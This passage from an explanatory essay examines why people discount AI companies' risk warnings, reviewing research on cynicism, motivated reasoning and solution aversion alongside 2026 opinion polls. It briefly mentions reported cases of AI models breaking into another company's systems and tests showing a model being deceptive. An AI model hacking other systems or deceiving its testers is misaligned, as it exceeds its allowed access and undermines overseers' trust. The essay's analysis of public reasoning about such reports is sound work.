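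For example, suppose an observer thinks that half of all people are basically selfish, that 20% of selfish people would volunteer at a hospital, and that 60% of the rest would. Of 100 people, 10 selfish ones and 30 others would volunteer, so the observer should think a given volunteer has a 25% chance of being selfish. An observer who says 40% is being too cynical by their own estimates, whatever the volunteer's real motives are.

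Critcher and Dunning found that people saw more self-interest in apparently selfless acts than their own beliefs implied, but about as much as their beliefs implied in apparently selfish acts. When participants learned that selfless behaviour was common, they reinterpreted it as more self-interested. In another study, participants read about real philanthropists and formed more cynical impressions the longer they considered the motives for the gifts.

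This is better evidence of a bias than a comparison with what people say about themselves. It also suggests that looking hard for a company's hidden motive can bias the conclusion, because people who look for long enough will probably find one. But Critcher and Dunning measured beliefs about motives, and someone who is too cynical about why a philanthropist funded a hospital can still accept that the hospital exists.

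Experiments described earlier suggest that cynicism about motives often has little effect on belief. The Dutch psychiatrists distrusted drug companies but discounted their trial only slightly, and the people estimating the value of coins in a jar still relied too much on a biased adviser. People may readily say that others are self-interested when asked, yet forget this when judging a particular claim. Evidence that people overestimate self-interest therefore does not show that they believe sources with a stake in the claim too little.

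### What suspicion does to belief

Heath mentions a classic experiment in which people read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro and learned that the student who wrote it had not chosen the topic. They still tended to conclude that the student supported Castro, though they had little reason to. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, because people assume that behaviour corresponds to a person's real attitudes.

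Steven Fein and his colleagues found in 1990 that suspicion could reduce this bias. When an essay's writer appeared to have an ulterior motive, such as pleasing a professor known to hold the same view, readers tended to withhold judgement about what the writer really thought. Experiments Fein published in 1996 indicated that suspicion made people think more carefully about the possible causes of someone's behaviour.

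Withholding judgement is different from rejecting what someone says. If an employee praises the boss's plan in front of the boss, a suspicious listener would say it is hard to know what the employee thinks, which is reasonable. A cynical listener would say the employee secretly thinks the plan is terrible. That conclusion requires further evidence, such as the employee rolling their eyes.

The readers in Fein's experiments were judging whether the writer was sincere, but a reader of an AI warning must also judge whether the warning is true. Doubting the company's sincerity is a reason to ignore its announcement, but not to believe the opposite. People in Fein's experiments only withheld judgement, so the results are weak evidence that suspicion makes people dismiss claims.

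The *persuasion knowledge model*, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, describes where such suspicions come from. Over their lives, people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and this knowledge can change what a message means to them. For example, a customer might enjoy a shop assistant's compliments until a friend explains that the assistant earns commission, and then see the compliments as a sales tactic.

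The term "criti-hype" may give readers of AI warnings persuasion knowledge. Whether this makes them wiser depends on whether companies really use the tactic and whether the particular warning is an example of it. Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi's meta-analysis of research on persuasion knowledge deals with the marketplace, where a sceptical customer mostly risks missing a good product. Someone who wrongly dismisses a report of danger may lose much more.

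### Who is prone to it

People differ in *conspiracy mentality*, a general tendency to believe that powerful groups secretly control events, as opposed to belief in any single conspiracy theory. In 2018 Roland Imhoff, Pia Lamberty and Olivier Klein reported that the stronger people's conspiracy mentality was, the less credible they found powerful sources of historical knowledge and the more credible they found powerless ones.

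Conspiracy mentality could lead someone to dismiss a large AI company's safety report. It could equally lead them to believe that AI is dangerous and that the companies are hiding how bad things are. A conspiracy-minded reader might therefore reject a warning from Anthropic and accept the same warning from an unknown blogger. Such a reader would find it hard to decide whether to trust Coxon's post, because he had worked inside two powerful companies but was now accusing them on his own. If someone rejects a warning regardless of who makes it, conspiracy mentality is probably not the explanation.

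In 2019 Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht reported that people tend to think cynics are more intelligent than others, although data from many countries showed that cynics generally did worse on tests of ability. They called this belief the "cynical genius illusion". More able people tended to be cynical only in societies where cynicism was justified, whereas less able people were cynical everywhere.

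Neither finding shows that a particular dismissal is wrong, and an individual cynic may be very clever. But the chance to gain a reputation for seeing through things is a reason to adopt cynical views, which makes the second claim, about convenience, somewhat more plausible.

### Are people cynical because it suits them?

To test this, an experiment has to make cynicism more convenient for some people than for others. Economists have done this with games played for money. The best-known example is the "corruption game", which Rafael Di Tella and colleagues used in Argentina in 2015. *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* re-examines their results and adds two new experiments.

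In the corruption game, an allocator and a seller each start with ten tokens. The allocator decides how many tokens to take from the seller or give away. At the same time, the seller decides whether to accept a side payment that makes everyone's tokens worth less. Some allocators could take up to eight tokens, others only two. The allocators knew that sellers were not told which limit applied, so the limit was no reason to think differently of the sellers. But allocators who could take eight tokens had more selfish behavior to excuse, and it would suit them to believe that most sellers were corrupt.

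The table shows the percentage of sellers the allocators thought were corrupt and the percentage who actually were. In the Swiss version, neutral observers also guessed this percentage.

| Experiment | Allocators who could take two | Allocators who could take eight | Neutral observers | Sellers who were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, first version | 49% | 69% | None | 75% |
| Argentina, second version | 48% | 64% | None | 66% |
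| Switzerland | 33% | 47% | 46% | 42% |

In every version, allocators with more to gain had a lower opinion of the sellers, so having something to gain from cynicism seems to make people more cynical. But these allocators were fairly accurate. In Switzerland they agreed almost exactly with the neutral observers, while the allocators who could take little were too trusting. The incentive seems to have corrected excess trust without making allocators unfairly cynical.

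Another possible explanation for the gap is that allocators who could take eight tokens forgot that sellers did not know this, and so expected them to behave worse in response. But the neutral observers in Switzerland read the instructions for one limit or the other, and the two groups' guesses did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because there were just 55 observers.

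The other new experiment, with 240 people in Zurich, used the game described earlier, in which a player can excuse taking an opponent's money as self-defence. Player A could take any even number of player B's ten chips. Player B could then spend remaining chips to take twice as many from A. The 62.5% of A players who took everything expected B to take 8.2 chips on average if A took none, while those who took less expected 4.2.

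This looks like people inventing an excuse, but they may have taken everything because they honestly feared what B would do. Comparing the players' guesses with those of neutral observers helps to settle which. On average, the players guessed 6.7 chips and the observers guessed 6.3, while B players actually chose 5.6. None of these differences was statistically significant. The gap between players and observers could plausibly range from about −0.9 to 1.8 chips (calculated from the standard errors), so the experiment rules out a large bias but not a small one.

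The researchers explain both sets of results with a simple model. The allocator benefits from money and from seeing a deserving partner do well, but suffers psychologically from believing something false. An allocator who leaves the partner some money enjoys doing so more if the partner seems deserving, and so always has some reason to think well of the partner. That reason weakens as the allocator takes more. In this model, the allocator's beliefs about the partner can become less generous, but never more cynical than the facts justify.

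The model assumes that the allocator cares at least a little about the partner's welfare. That is reasonable for two students in a laboratory, but many people have no wish to see an AI company do well. A reader who dislikes the company has less reason to think well of it, so the model's reassuring result might not hold. Nobody tested this, and the researchers accept that unfairly cynical beliefs may occur in other settings.

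### Resenting the person who warns

Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, studied something closer to resentment of a warning. They used meat eaters' opinions of vegetarians to examine how people protect themselves from an expected reproach by disparaging those with moral motives. In one experiment, meat eaters who considered how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians gave lower ratings than those who rated first.

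Someone who uses a chatbot all day might resent a safety researcher who seems to disapprove, as a meat eater might resent a vegetarian. But Minson and Monin measured people's opinions of vegetarians, not whether people believed what vegetarians say about how farms treat animals.

No experiment seems to have varied how convenient it is to distrust a speaker and then measured whether people believe the speaker's finding. For AI, researchers could tell some participants that they will have to stop using a favourite chatbot if a safety report is sound, and tell others that nothing will change. They could then ask both groups, and a neutral group who don't use chatbots, what motivated the report and whether its results are correct. If only the first group suspected the motives more than the neutral group did, this would be good evidence of motivated cynicism. Researchers would still need to separate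 cynicism about the source from a wish that the report were wrong.

Readers can't easily run this test on themselves. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross) argues that people see others as more prone to bias than themselves, partly because they give too much credence to their own introspection. A sceptic who looks inward will probably find only good reasons for distrusting AI companies. People who accuse the sceptic of motivated cynicism are guessing at a convenient motive behind someone else's judgement, so they may be guilty of naive cynicism themselves. *Naïve Cynicism* (Benforado and Hanson, 2008) applies the idea to policy debates, where each side can easily explain away the other by attributing such motives to it.

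### How the labels compare

None of these studies tested belief in a finding about AI risk. The table gives the answers to the other three questions.

| Label | Shown in experiments? | Shown for scientific or risk findings? | Larger than the warranted discount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive cynicism | Yes, for predictions of how others divide credit and blame | No | Too cynical about others' bias, but unknown for belief in what they report |
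| Extrinsic incentives bias | Yes, for guesses about why people work | No | Probably too cynical about motives, but unknown for belief |
| Suspicion of ulterior motives | Yes, for judging a writer's sincerity | No | No sign of it, since people mostly withheld judgement |
| Persuasion knowledge | Yes, mainly for advertising and sales | No | Depends on whether the knowledge is accurate |
| Conspiracy mentality | Yes, as a difference between people in how they treat powerful sources | Only for historical claims | Unknown |
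| Motivated cynicism | In part, in games played for money | No | No in those games, and unknown elsewhere |

### Profiting from a warning and believing it

Hotels often ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. Cardiff University's *The ambivalence of cynicism* uses this as an example of a stated motive that hides a less noble one, since the hotel mainly wants to cut costs. A guest who realises this is right about the hotel's motive. But washing fewer towels still saves water, so the guest has learned nothing about whether reusing them helps the environment.

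When people find a selfish motive, they tend to rule out a sincere one. Research on work suggests that people often have both. In a 2015 review of studies of pay and motivation, Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang found no form of extrinsic motivation that was associated with lower intrinsic motivation. An AI company may employ people who enjoy high salaries, believe that their work could be dangerous and think the public should know about the danger.

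Jobs like Hubinger's depend partly on employers thinking that AI systems might misbehave, which gives him an interest in the danger being real. But people who already fear AI are also more likely to apply for such jobs, so some of them probably held that belief before they were hired. The link between his job and his opinion therefore doesn't show which caused the other.

Lin-Healy and Small (2012) draw a similar distinction for charity. Someone who donates to leukaemia research while a friend has the disease might gain the friend's gratitude. If the friend has died, the donor can't gain that way, but the death is still why they chose that charity. A personal connection can explain why people care about a cause without making them selfish, or wrong about the disease.

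Sincerity doesn't settle whether a claim is true either. Employees of a company that benefits from talk of powerful AI may come to believe such talk because everyone around them does, or because it makes their work seem important. Seymour accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but still had to give separate reasons for thinking them wrong.

Whether a company would have reported a risk finding even if it were false matters more than the company's motives. Suppose a reader is certain that a company cares only about money. If outsiders can check its tests, it might announce a real danger with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.1, because getting caught would be expensive. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and should raise the reader's belief that the danger is real from 20% to 60%. If nobody can check, the same company, with the same motive, might announce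 real and false dangers equally often, and the reader's belief should stay at 20%.

People who react only to the greed can lose something valuable. Hafenbrädl, who studies why people condemn those who gain from doing good, recalls how a fundraiser's company collapsed and donations to the charities he represented fell steeply. The charities had been able to spend the money he raised, whatever anyone thought of his motives. Similarly, a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face will learn more by asking Hugging Face than by working out why OpenAI published the story.

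## Check whether the distrust came after the conclusion

In the explanations so far, people distrust the company first and disbelieve the finding as a result. The order can also be reversed. Someone reads that an AI model has broken into another company's network, dislikes the news, decides it can't be right, and only then remembers that AI companies exaggerate. If a friend asks why they don't believe it, they will sincerely answer "hype", although that played no part in their decision.

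Distrusting a source because its conclusion is unwelcome would be *motivated reasoning*. Experiments that put different names on the same report can't detect it, because the conclusion never changes. Researchers have to keep the source the same, change what it concludes, and see whether people's trust in the source changes.

### Who counts as an expert

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) did this with invented scientists in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They surveyed 1,500 American adults (The Journalist's Resource, *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*). Participants read about a scientist who had a doctorate from one major university, a post at another, and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some read that he thought the risk from climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns was high, and others that he thought it was low or uncertain. All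 of them then judged whether he was an expert.

His credentials were the same each time, but their answers depended heavily on whether he agreed with people like them. When he called climate change an established risk, participants with individualistic values, who tend to be friendly to commerce and industry, were over 70 percentage points less likely than participants with egalitarian values to consider him an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than the individualists to consider him an expert.

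Some distrust that comes after the conclusion may be reasonable, even though it looks like bias. Most people would think less of an astronomy professor who announced that the Moon was hollow, and they would be right to. In the earlier worked example, readers who had thought the dangerous capability unlikely were right to become more suspicious of the company than readers who had expected it. Trust in a source can reasonably depend on whether it agrees with what people already believed, provided they had good grounds for those beliefs.

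People go wrong when they use the lowered trust as a further reason for their original opinion. If they count scientists as experts only when those scientists agree with them, they will always find that the experts support their opinion. Yale Scientific reports that both cultural groups in the study tended to think the scientific consensus was on their side. Kahan and his colleagues checked these beliefs against the National Academy's reports and found that neither group was more likely to be right.

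A sceptic might decide that any computer scientist who worries about AI has been taken in by the industry, and later observe that no serious computer scientist worries about AI. The sceptic has made the second claim true by not counting those who worry as serious, so it isn't evidence against the risk.

### Saying that science cannot answer the question

People can also keep their opinion by rejecting the method. The psychologist Geoffrey Munro tested this in 2010 using research abstracts on whether homosexuality is linked to mental illness. Participants who read abstracts that contradicted their beliefs were more inclined to say that scientific methods could not answer the question than those who read supporting abstracts. According to the magazine *The Psychologist*, the first group also became more doubtful that science could answer unrelated questions, such as whether herbal supplements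 affect health. Munro called this the *scientific impotence excuse*.

Later experiments found similar results on less sensitive subjects. Eva Thomm and colleagues confirmed most of Munro's predictions using research on whether repeating a school year helps pupils. German researchers then tested the idea on 901 adults, about half of whom believed that acupuncture was better than massage for back pain, while the rest had no opinion. Participants read eight short descriptions of studies. The researchers reversed the conclusions by swapping the words "acupuncture" and "massage", so the methods stayed the same.

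Participants then rated statements such as "science cannot provide answers" on a scale from 1 to 6, where higher scores meant more agreement.

| What the eight studies found | Believers in acupuncture | People with no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Acupuncture works better | 2.68 | 2.95 |
| Massage works better | 3.08 | 2.90 |
| Four studies on each side | 3.57 | 3.76 |

Unwelcome results made the believers more willing to say that science couldn't answer the question, but didn't affect people with no opinion. The effect was fairly small (0.39 standard deviations), and even believers who saw unwelcome results still disagreed with that claim on average. Mixed results had a much larger effect, including on people with no opinion. Someone who says that nobody can really know whether AI is dangerous may therefore be reacting to disagreement among experts rather than protecting a belief.

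The researchers had also excluded anyone who had received acupuncture in the previous ten years, so the believers probably had little invested in being right. They still showed the effect. Perhaps people become attached to any opinion they hold. Or perhaps the believers weren't attached to theirs and just thought that a method that gave the wrong answer must be a bad one.

Some critics say that no test can show a language model being deceptive, because a language model has no intentions. That is a serious argument, but it applies equally to tests in which the model behaves honestly. A critic who uses it to reject a test showing deception, but cites a test showing honesty as reassurance, is using the argument as an excuse.

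### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion means doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) suggested that this explains part of the political divide over climate change.

In one of their four studies, some participants read that climate change could be solved by profitable green technology, and others read that it could be solved by more government regulation, such as a tax on carbon pollution. They then answered questions about how far temperatures would rise and whether humans were responsible. VICE News reported that 55% of Republicans who read about free-market solutions agreed with a scientific panel's estimate of the rise, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. The proposed solution made little difference to Democrats' belief in human-caused climate change.

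Campbell and Kay found that people other than conservatives also doubt a problem when they dislike the solution. In another study, about crime instead of climate, supporters of gun control played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

This design is better than reversing a scientist's conclusion because Campbell and Kay assigned the remedies at random, so the two groups of Republicans should have held much the same views about the climate beforehand. The merits of a carbon tax have no bearing on how much warming to expect without one, so the drop from 55% to 22% is hard to defend as caution.

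The result could still have a different cause. A Republican who reads a call for a carbon tax may conclude that the writer is a political opponent and trust the whole article less. In that case, distrust still comes before disbelief. Some participants may also have used the question about temperature to say what they thought of the tax.

Such a large effect needs repeating. A project published in 2026 repeated studies from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and reproduced the original pattern for about half of them, with effects typically less than half the original size. The follow-ups to Campbell and Kay's work are encouraging, though few are exact repeats:

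- The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, discussed a 2017 study by Graham Dixon and colleagues in which conservatives became more accepting of climate change after reading about possible free-market solutions. This is close to the original experiment.
- Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, took issues that did not divide Americans politically and paired them with liberal or conservative solutions. In four experiments, the issues began to divide people. But the researchers measured how important or concerning people found an issue, which is different from whether they believed a finding, and two of them had proposed the original theory.
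- Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, measured trust in the person giving the warning, and their results were mixed.

Beall and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant to people who cite the source as their reason for dismissing evidence. They showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by an invented scientist, Dr Wilson, about the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some versions he only described the danger, and in others he also proposed a mild law, such as signs about hand washing, or a controversial one, such as compulsory annual flu shots.

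Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Dr Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the controversial proposal for severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and those for climate change and marijuana made no significant difference. These are averages across everyone who read the article, so if people who liked a climate law trusted him more and people who hated it trusted him less, the two reactions could have cancelled out.

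Solution aversion does comparatively well on the four questions asked of every label. Experiments have shown it, including for beliefs about a scientific risk, and people probably discount the evidence more than they should when the proposed remedy is irrelevant to judging the source. Nobody seems to have shown it for AI risk.

That condition about the source matters more for AI than for the climate. If an AI company reports a danger and then asks for licensing rules that would shut out smaller rivals, it stands to gain from exaggerating the danger. A reader who then believes the report less might be showing solution aversion, or might have noticed the conflict of interest. It would be easier to tell which if someone with nothing to gain had proposed the rules.

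### Two readers of one report

Suppose the company in the worked example announces that its model can break into well-defended networks, and two readers dismiss the announcement.

The first is a retired advertising copywriter with no stake in AI. His career has led him to think there is a 90% chance that any company making such an announcement is hyping. Applying Bayes' rule, he raises his belief in the capability from 20% to only about 22%.

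The second runs a small business that depends on the model. She thinks the chance of hype is 50%, which should take her from 20% to 32%. But customers would leave if the model were dangerous, so she looks hard for reasons to doubt the announcement, gives it much less weight than her 50% estimate justifies, and also ends up at 22%.

Both readers say the company is exaggerating to attract investors, so a survey would record the same belief and explanation from each. Statisticians call it an *identification problem* when different causes would produce the same data, so the data can't be used to tell them apart.

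The copywriter may be over-discounting too. If the company's record justifies only a 50% suspicion, he should have believed the announcement more than he did. But his mistake would be overestimating how often companies lie, and he might correct it if he learned that this company's earlier reports had held up. That evidence would do less to change the business owner's mind, because the owner's error didn't come from a wrong estimate. Someone can therefore over-discount a claim without engaging in motivated reasoning.

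James Druckman and Mary McGrath applied this point to research on climate opinion in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). A common explanation for the gap between Democrats and Republicans is that people reject information that contradicts their beliefs. Druckman and McGrath argued that the evidence fits another theory equally well, in which people try to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible.

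In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a related objection to experiments on political reasoning. When researchers reverse a study's conclusion, they change both whether readers like it and whether it fits what readers already believed. Random assignment can't separate the two effects, because the versions differ in both ways. The objection applies to Kahan and colleagues' experiment as well as to Munro's. An individualist who had read for years that the climate evidence was shaky could honestly judge that a scientist who called it settled was less of an expert.

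Surveys can also leave it unclear whether a belief or a policy preference came first. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed in climate change more strongly also supported climate policies more, whether they were Democrats, independents or Republicans. Belief may lead to support, but they pointed out that opposition to the policies might instead reduce belief.

Motives may still have an effect. In an experiment published in 1987, Ziva Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but men's caffeine habits made no such difference. The gap among women appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. If people who consumed a lot of caffeine had doubted the article because they knew more about caffeine, men who used a lot of it should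 have doubted the article too. Women who had drunk coffee for years without falling ill had some evidence that the men lacked, but that doesn't easily explain why the seriousness of the risk mattered.

Other attempts to create a motive have failed. In an experiment with about 4,000 American adults, economists let some participants choose between keeping $20 and donating it to fight climate change, while others could only divide the money between climate charities. The first group had a reason to persuade themselves that humans weren't to blame for climate change, but the economists found no sign that they did. Twenty dollars may have been too little to need an excuse, and many participants had probably made up their minds long before.

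The evidence for motivated reasoning is mixed on the four questions. Experiments have shown that it happens in general, and Kunda's shows it fairly convincingly for a finding about risk, but many of the best-known studies can't separate it from honest disagreement about what to trust. None of the studies described here concerned AI. We usually don't know whether motivated reasoning makes people discount evidence more than they should, because researchers seldom establish how much readers should have believed.

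### Motives that could affect views of AI risk

People could have several reasons to hope a warning about AI is wrong. Similar motives could also lead people to accept a weak warning too readily.

| Motive | How it could lead someone to dismiss a finding | How it could lead someone to accept one |
|---|---|---|
| Career and professional pride | A professor has argued for years that language models are too shallow to be dangerous | A safety researcher has built a career on the danger |
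| Views about regulation or a pause | An investor hates the idea of government control of software | A campaigner has always wanted to rein in technology companies |
| Commitment to other AI harms | An expert on discrimination fears losing attention and funding | The same expert sees another reason to restrain the companies |
| Fear | A parent can't bear to think that the danger is real | An anxious reader takes an ambiguous test result as proof |

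The campaigner's case is what Kafka and colleagues call *solution attraction*, where people exaggerate a problem when they like the proposed remedy. Anyone who accuses AI sceptics of solution aversion should therefore ask whether people who believe in AI risk want the remedy for other reasons.

The evidence that these motives, including career and money, affect beliefs about AI is circumstantial. Some heads of companies that stand to profit from AI have played down the danger and others have stressed it, so financial interest alone can't explain both positions.

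There is some AI-specific evidence of dislike of regulation, but it concerns political behaviour rather than belief. OpenAI's opposition to the California safety bill shows that the motive exists, but people can oppose regulation without denying the risks it is meant to address.

Hanna and Bender are openly concerned about present harms, which gives them a reason to wish that talk of extinction would stop. But this doesn't show that the wish came before their doubts. They may have examined the claims about extinction, found them weak, and then resented the attention those claims received.

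Fear has the least AI-specific evidence of the four. Kunda's study of caffeine drinkers suggests that a personal threat can make people harder to convince. But the women in that study had a particular habit to defend, whereas a catastrophic AI would threaten nearly everyone. If fear generally led to denial, it would be odd for some of the people who know these systems best to say so readily that they are frightened.

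### Signs that the conclusion came first

The most useful sign is distrust that disappears when the same company reports something welcome. The business owner might dismiss her supplier's safety test as marketing, then repeat the supplier's claim that its new model makes programmers twice as productive. Both make the product look powerful, and the company could profit from exaggerating either. If her objection were hype, she should doubt the productivity claim too.

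A sceptic who reasons soundly can trust a company's welcome reassurances more than its unwelcome warnings, so the comparison has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the company told the copywriter that its model could *not* break into networks. Because he thinks companies exaggerate danger, he would consider this announcement unusual for a hyping company and take it more seriously. If each kind of company issues this denial whenever it would not have announced the danger, his belief in the capability should fall from 20% to about 12%, whereas the opposite announcement raised it by only two points.

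If someone praised a company's openness in March and called it a publicity machine in April, after it had published an alarming test result, the result probably caused the distrust. Old posts or emails are better evidence of this than memory, since people may sincerely remember having been suspicious all along. The change could still be reasonable if the result contradicted something the person had good evidence for.

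A reader's response when someone answers the objection can also be a clue. Suppose a reader objects that only the company has tested the model, and a university then repeats the test and gets the same result. The reader might then say that laboratory tests prove nothing about the real world. That may be correct, and people often have more than one good objection. But if that was always their main objection, they had no need to mention the company. A reader who finds a new objection each time, and can't describe any result that would change their mind, probably didn't reject the finding because of who reported it.

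## Compare with what surveys and experiments on AI risk have found

Most of the evidence so far comes from research on medicine, weather, advertising and politics. Research on attitudes to AI risk is newer and consists largely of opinion polls. These polls can test the common assumption that people who distrust AI companies tend to dismiss the danger.

### Distrust and concern in the same poll

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not.

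These groups must overlap. Of every 100 people, 74 were distrustful and 73 were concerned about human survival, so at least 47 were both, or 64% of the distrustful people. At most 25 could have been distrustful and unconcerned, because only 25 were unconcerned. Rounding could shift these figures by about a point.

Possibly no one was both distrustful and unconcerned, because all 25 unconcerned people could have been among the 26 of the 100 who did not say they distrusted the leaders. People can dismiss the danger without being hostile to the industry. For example, President Trump calls the fears about AI a hoax and supports developing the technology further, according to Interia's Polish news report *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*

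The poll doesn't show whether distrust makes people less concerned. If only 47% of respondents were both distrustful and concerned, then 64% of distrustful respondents were concerned, compared with all of the others. If the overlap was as large as possible, 99% of distrustful respondents were concerned and none of the others were. Quinnipiac would have to report concern separately for distrustful and trusting respondents to show which case is closer to the truth.

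The minimum possible overlap is also smaller for stronger opinions. Only 38% were very concerned, so we can be sure only that at least 12% were both very concerned and distrustful. And someone who worries that AI "could potentially" threaten humanity may still reject a particular company's test result.

Other polls from the same weeks found similar levels of concern:

- Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults in the four days to 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, compared with 13% who thought it would be bad.
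- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.
- The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.
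- In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 15% thought the risk very small and 7% saw none. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same polling, says that more than half of adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany also saw at least a moderate risk.

### How distrust can raise concern

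The Reuters/Ipsos question suggests why distrust and concern go together easily. People who worry that companies are doing too little to prevent serious harm believe that such harm is possible and doubt that the companies are careful. Someone who dismisses warnings as hype has a different doubt, about whether the companies are truthful. The same person can have both doubts, though the first tends to raise concern about AI and the second tends to lower it.

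In the earlier invented example, a reader who was sure the company was honest put the probability of the dangerous capability at 82% after the announcement, and a reader who was sure it was hyping stayed at 20%. If the first reader also thinks the company is careful and would fail to prevent harm from a dangerous model one time in ten, that reader should put the probability of harm at about 8% (0.82 × 0.1). If the second reader thinks the company is reckless and would fail half the time, that reader should put it at 10% (0.2 × 0.5), which is slightly higher even though the second reader gave the warning no weight.

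A poll about concern can't show whether people discount AI companies' reports too much. Someone could tell a Quinnipiac pollster that AI is a threat and that the companies building it can't be trusted, and still give those companies' reports too little weight.

Trust also seems to have fallen recently while concern has risen. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten American adults said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) reported from the same survey that young adults had become more sceptical about AI's overall impact and businesses' use of it. The two changes may have had a common cause, such as fear for jobs, but they don't suggest that growing distrust was making people dismiss the danger.

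Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) came closer to separating reactions to a warning from trust in the person who gave it. It quoted Elon Musk's claim that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked respondents about their trust in him. His warnings affected many of them, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

### Has anyone asked whether the warnings are marketing?

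No published poll seems to have asked whether people think AI companies' warnings are sincere or a form of marketing. This is surprising, given how often commentators call the warnings marketing.

The closest question comes from a CBS News (2026) poll in May, which asked Americans what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. Some 78% said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share said they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% said the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must therefore have said the companies wanted both power and scientific and medical advances, so many people evidently don't think a selfish motive rules out a better one.

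That question was about why companies promote AI, and people might explain warnings about AI differently. A useful poll would also need a separate question on whether the warnings are true, because someone can think a warning is both a sales tactic and correct.

Polls that mention a warning's author don't fill the gap either. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. This doesn't show that they believed an AI company's leader, because they may not have known the prediction was his, or may have agreed with it for reasons of their own.

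In a September Opinium poll, reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four Britons said warnings about AI had led them to use it less or stop altogether. Opinium's Priya Minhas thought that warnings from people inside the industry were getting through. Yet three in five Britons say they aren't fans of the AI giants, according to Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*.

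Most Britons did not say the warnings had changed their habits, and people's reports of their own habits are unreliable. Still, if the warnings drive away even some customers, they are an odd way to advertise a chatbot. The poll doesn't test whether warnings attract investors, which Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes as their real commercial use.

### Reasons people gave in 2023

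Polls that measure concern about AI don't show why a minority is unconcerned. The most detailed evidence on their reasons is from 2023, when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

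Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorized the written explanations of 342 people who disagreed with the statement. An explanation could fall into more than one category.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
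| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Distrust of the industry is not on the list. The smallest category contained only two people, so the researchers would probably have added a category for distrust if more than a few people had mentioned it.

One quoted comment does criticise "tech giants" for failing to take responsibility for social media, but its author gave this as a reason to understand people who worry about AI. Another respondent remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. That resembles the cry-wolf effect, although the false alarm was the respondent's own. A third could not get Apple's Siri to transcribe text messages reliably and concluded that dangerous AI was far off, which is a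 judgement about AI capability based on a disappointing product.

The survey may have missed some distrust because of how it asked the question. People had to explain their response to a statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so many of them talked about those two threats. The request for an explanation didn't ask them to consider who was behind the statement or what those people stood to gain. The statement was also an opinion about priorities, not a finding about risk.

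Rethink Priorities also warned that people may not know their real reasons. Some who said climate change was more urgent may have been put off by technology companies without realising it.

The survey is best read as a record of opinion at the time. In 21.6% of the explanations, respondents said that AI was not yet a threat. Nobody had then heard of AI agents breaking into another company's systems, and the accusation that AI companies warn of extinction to attract investors was less familiar. A repeat in 2026 might find that far more people mention the industry.

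### What specialists object to

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine learning experience, mostly academics, about nine statements. Some concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

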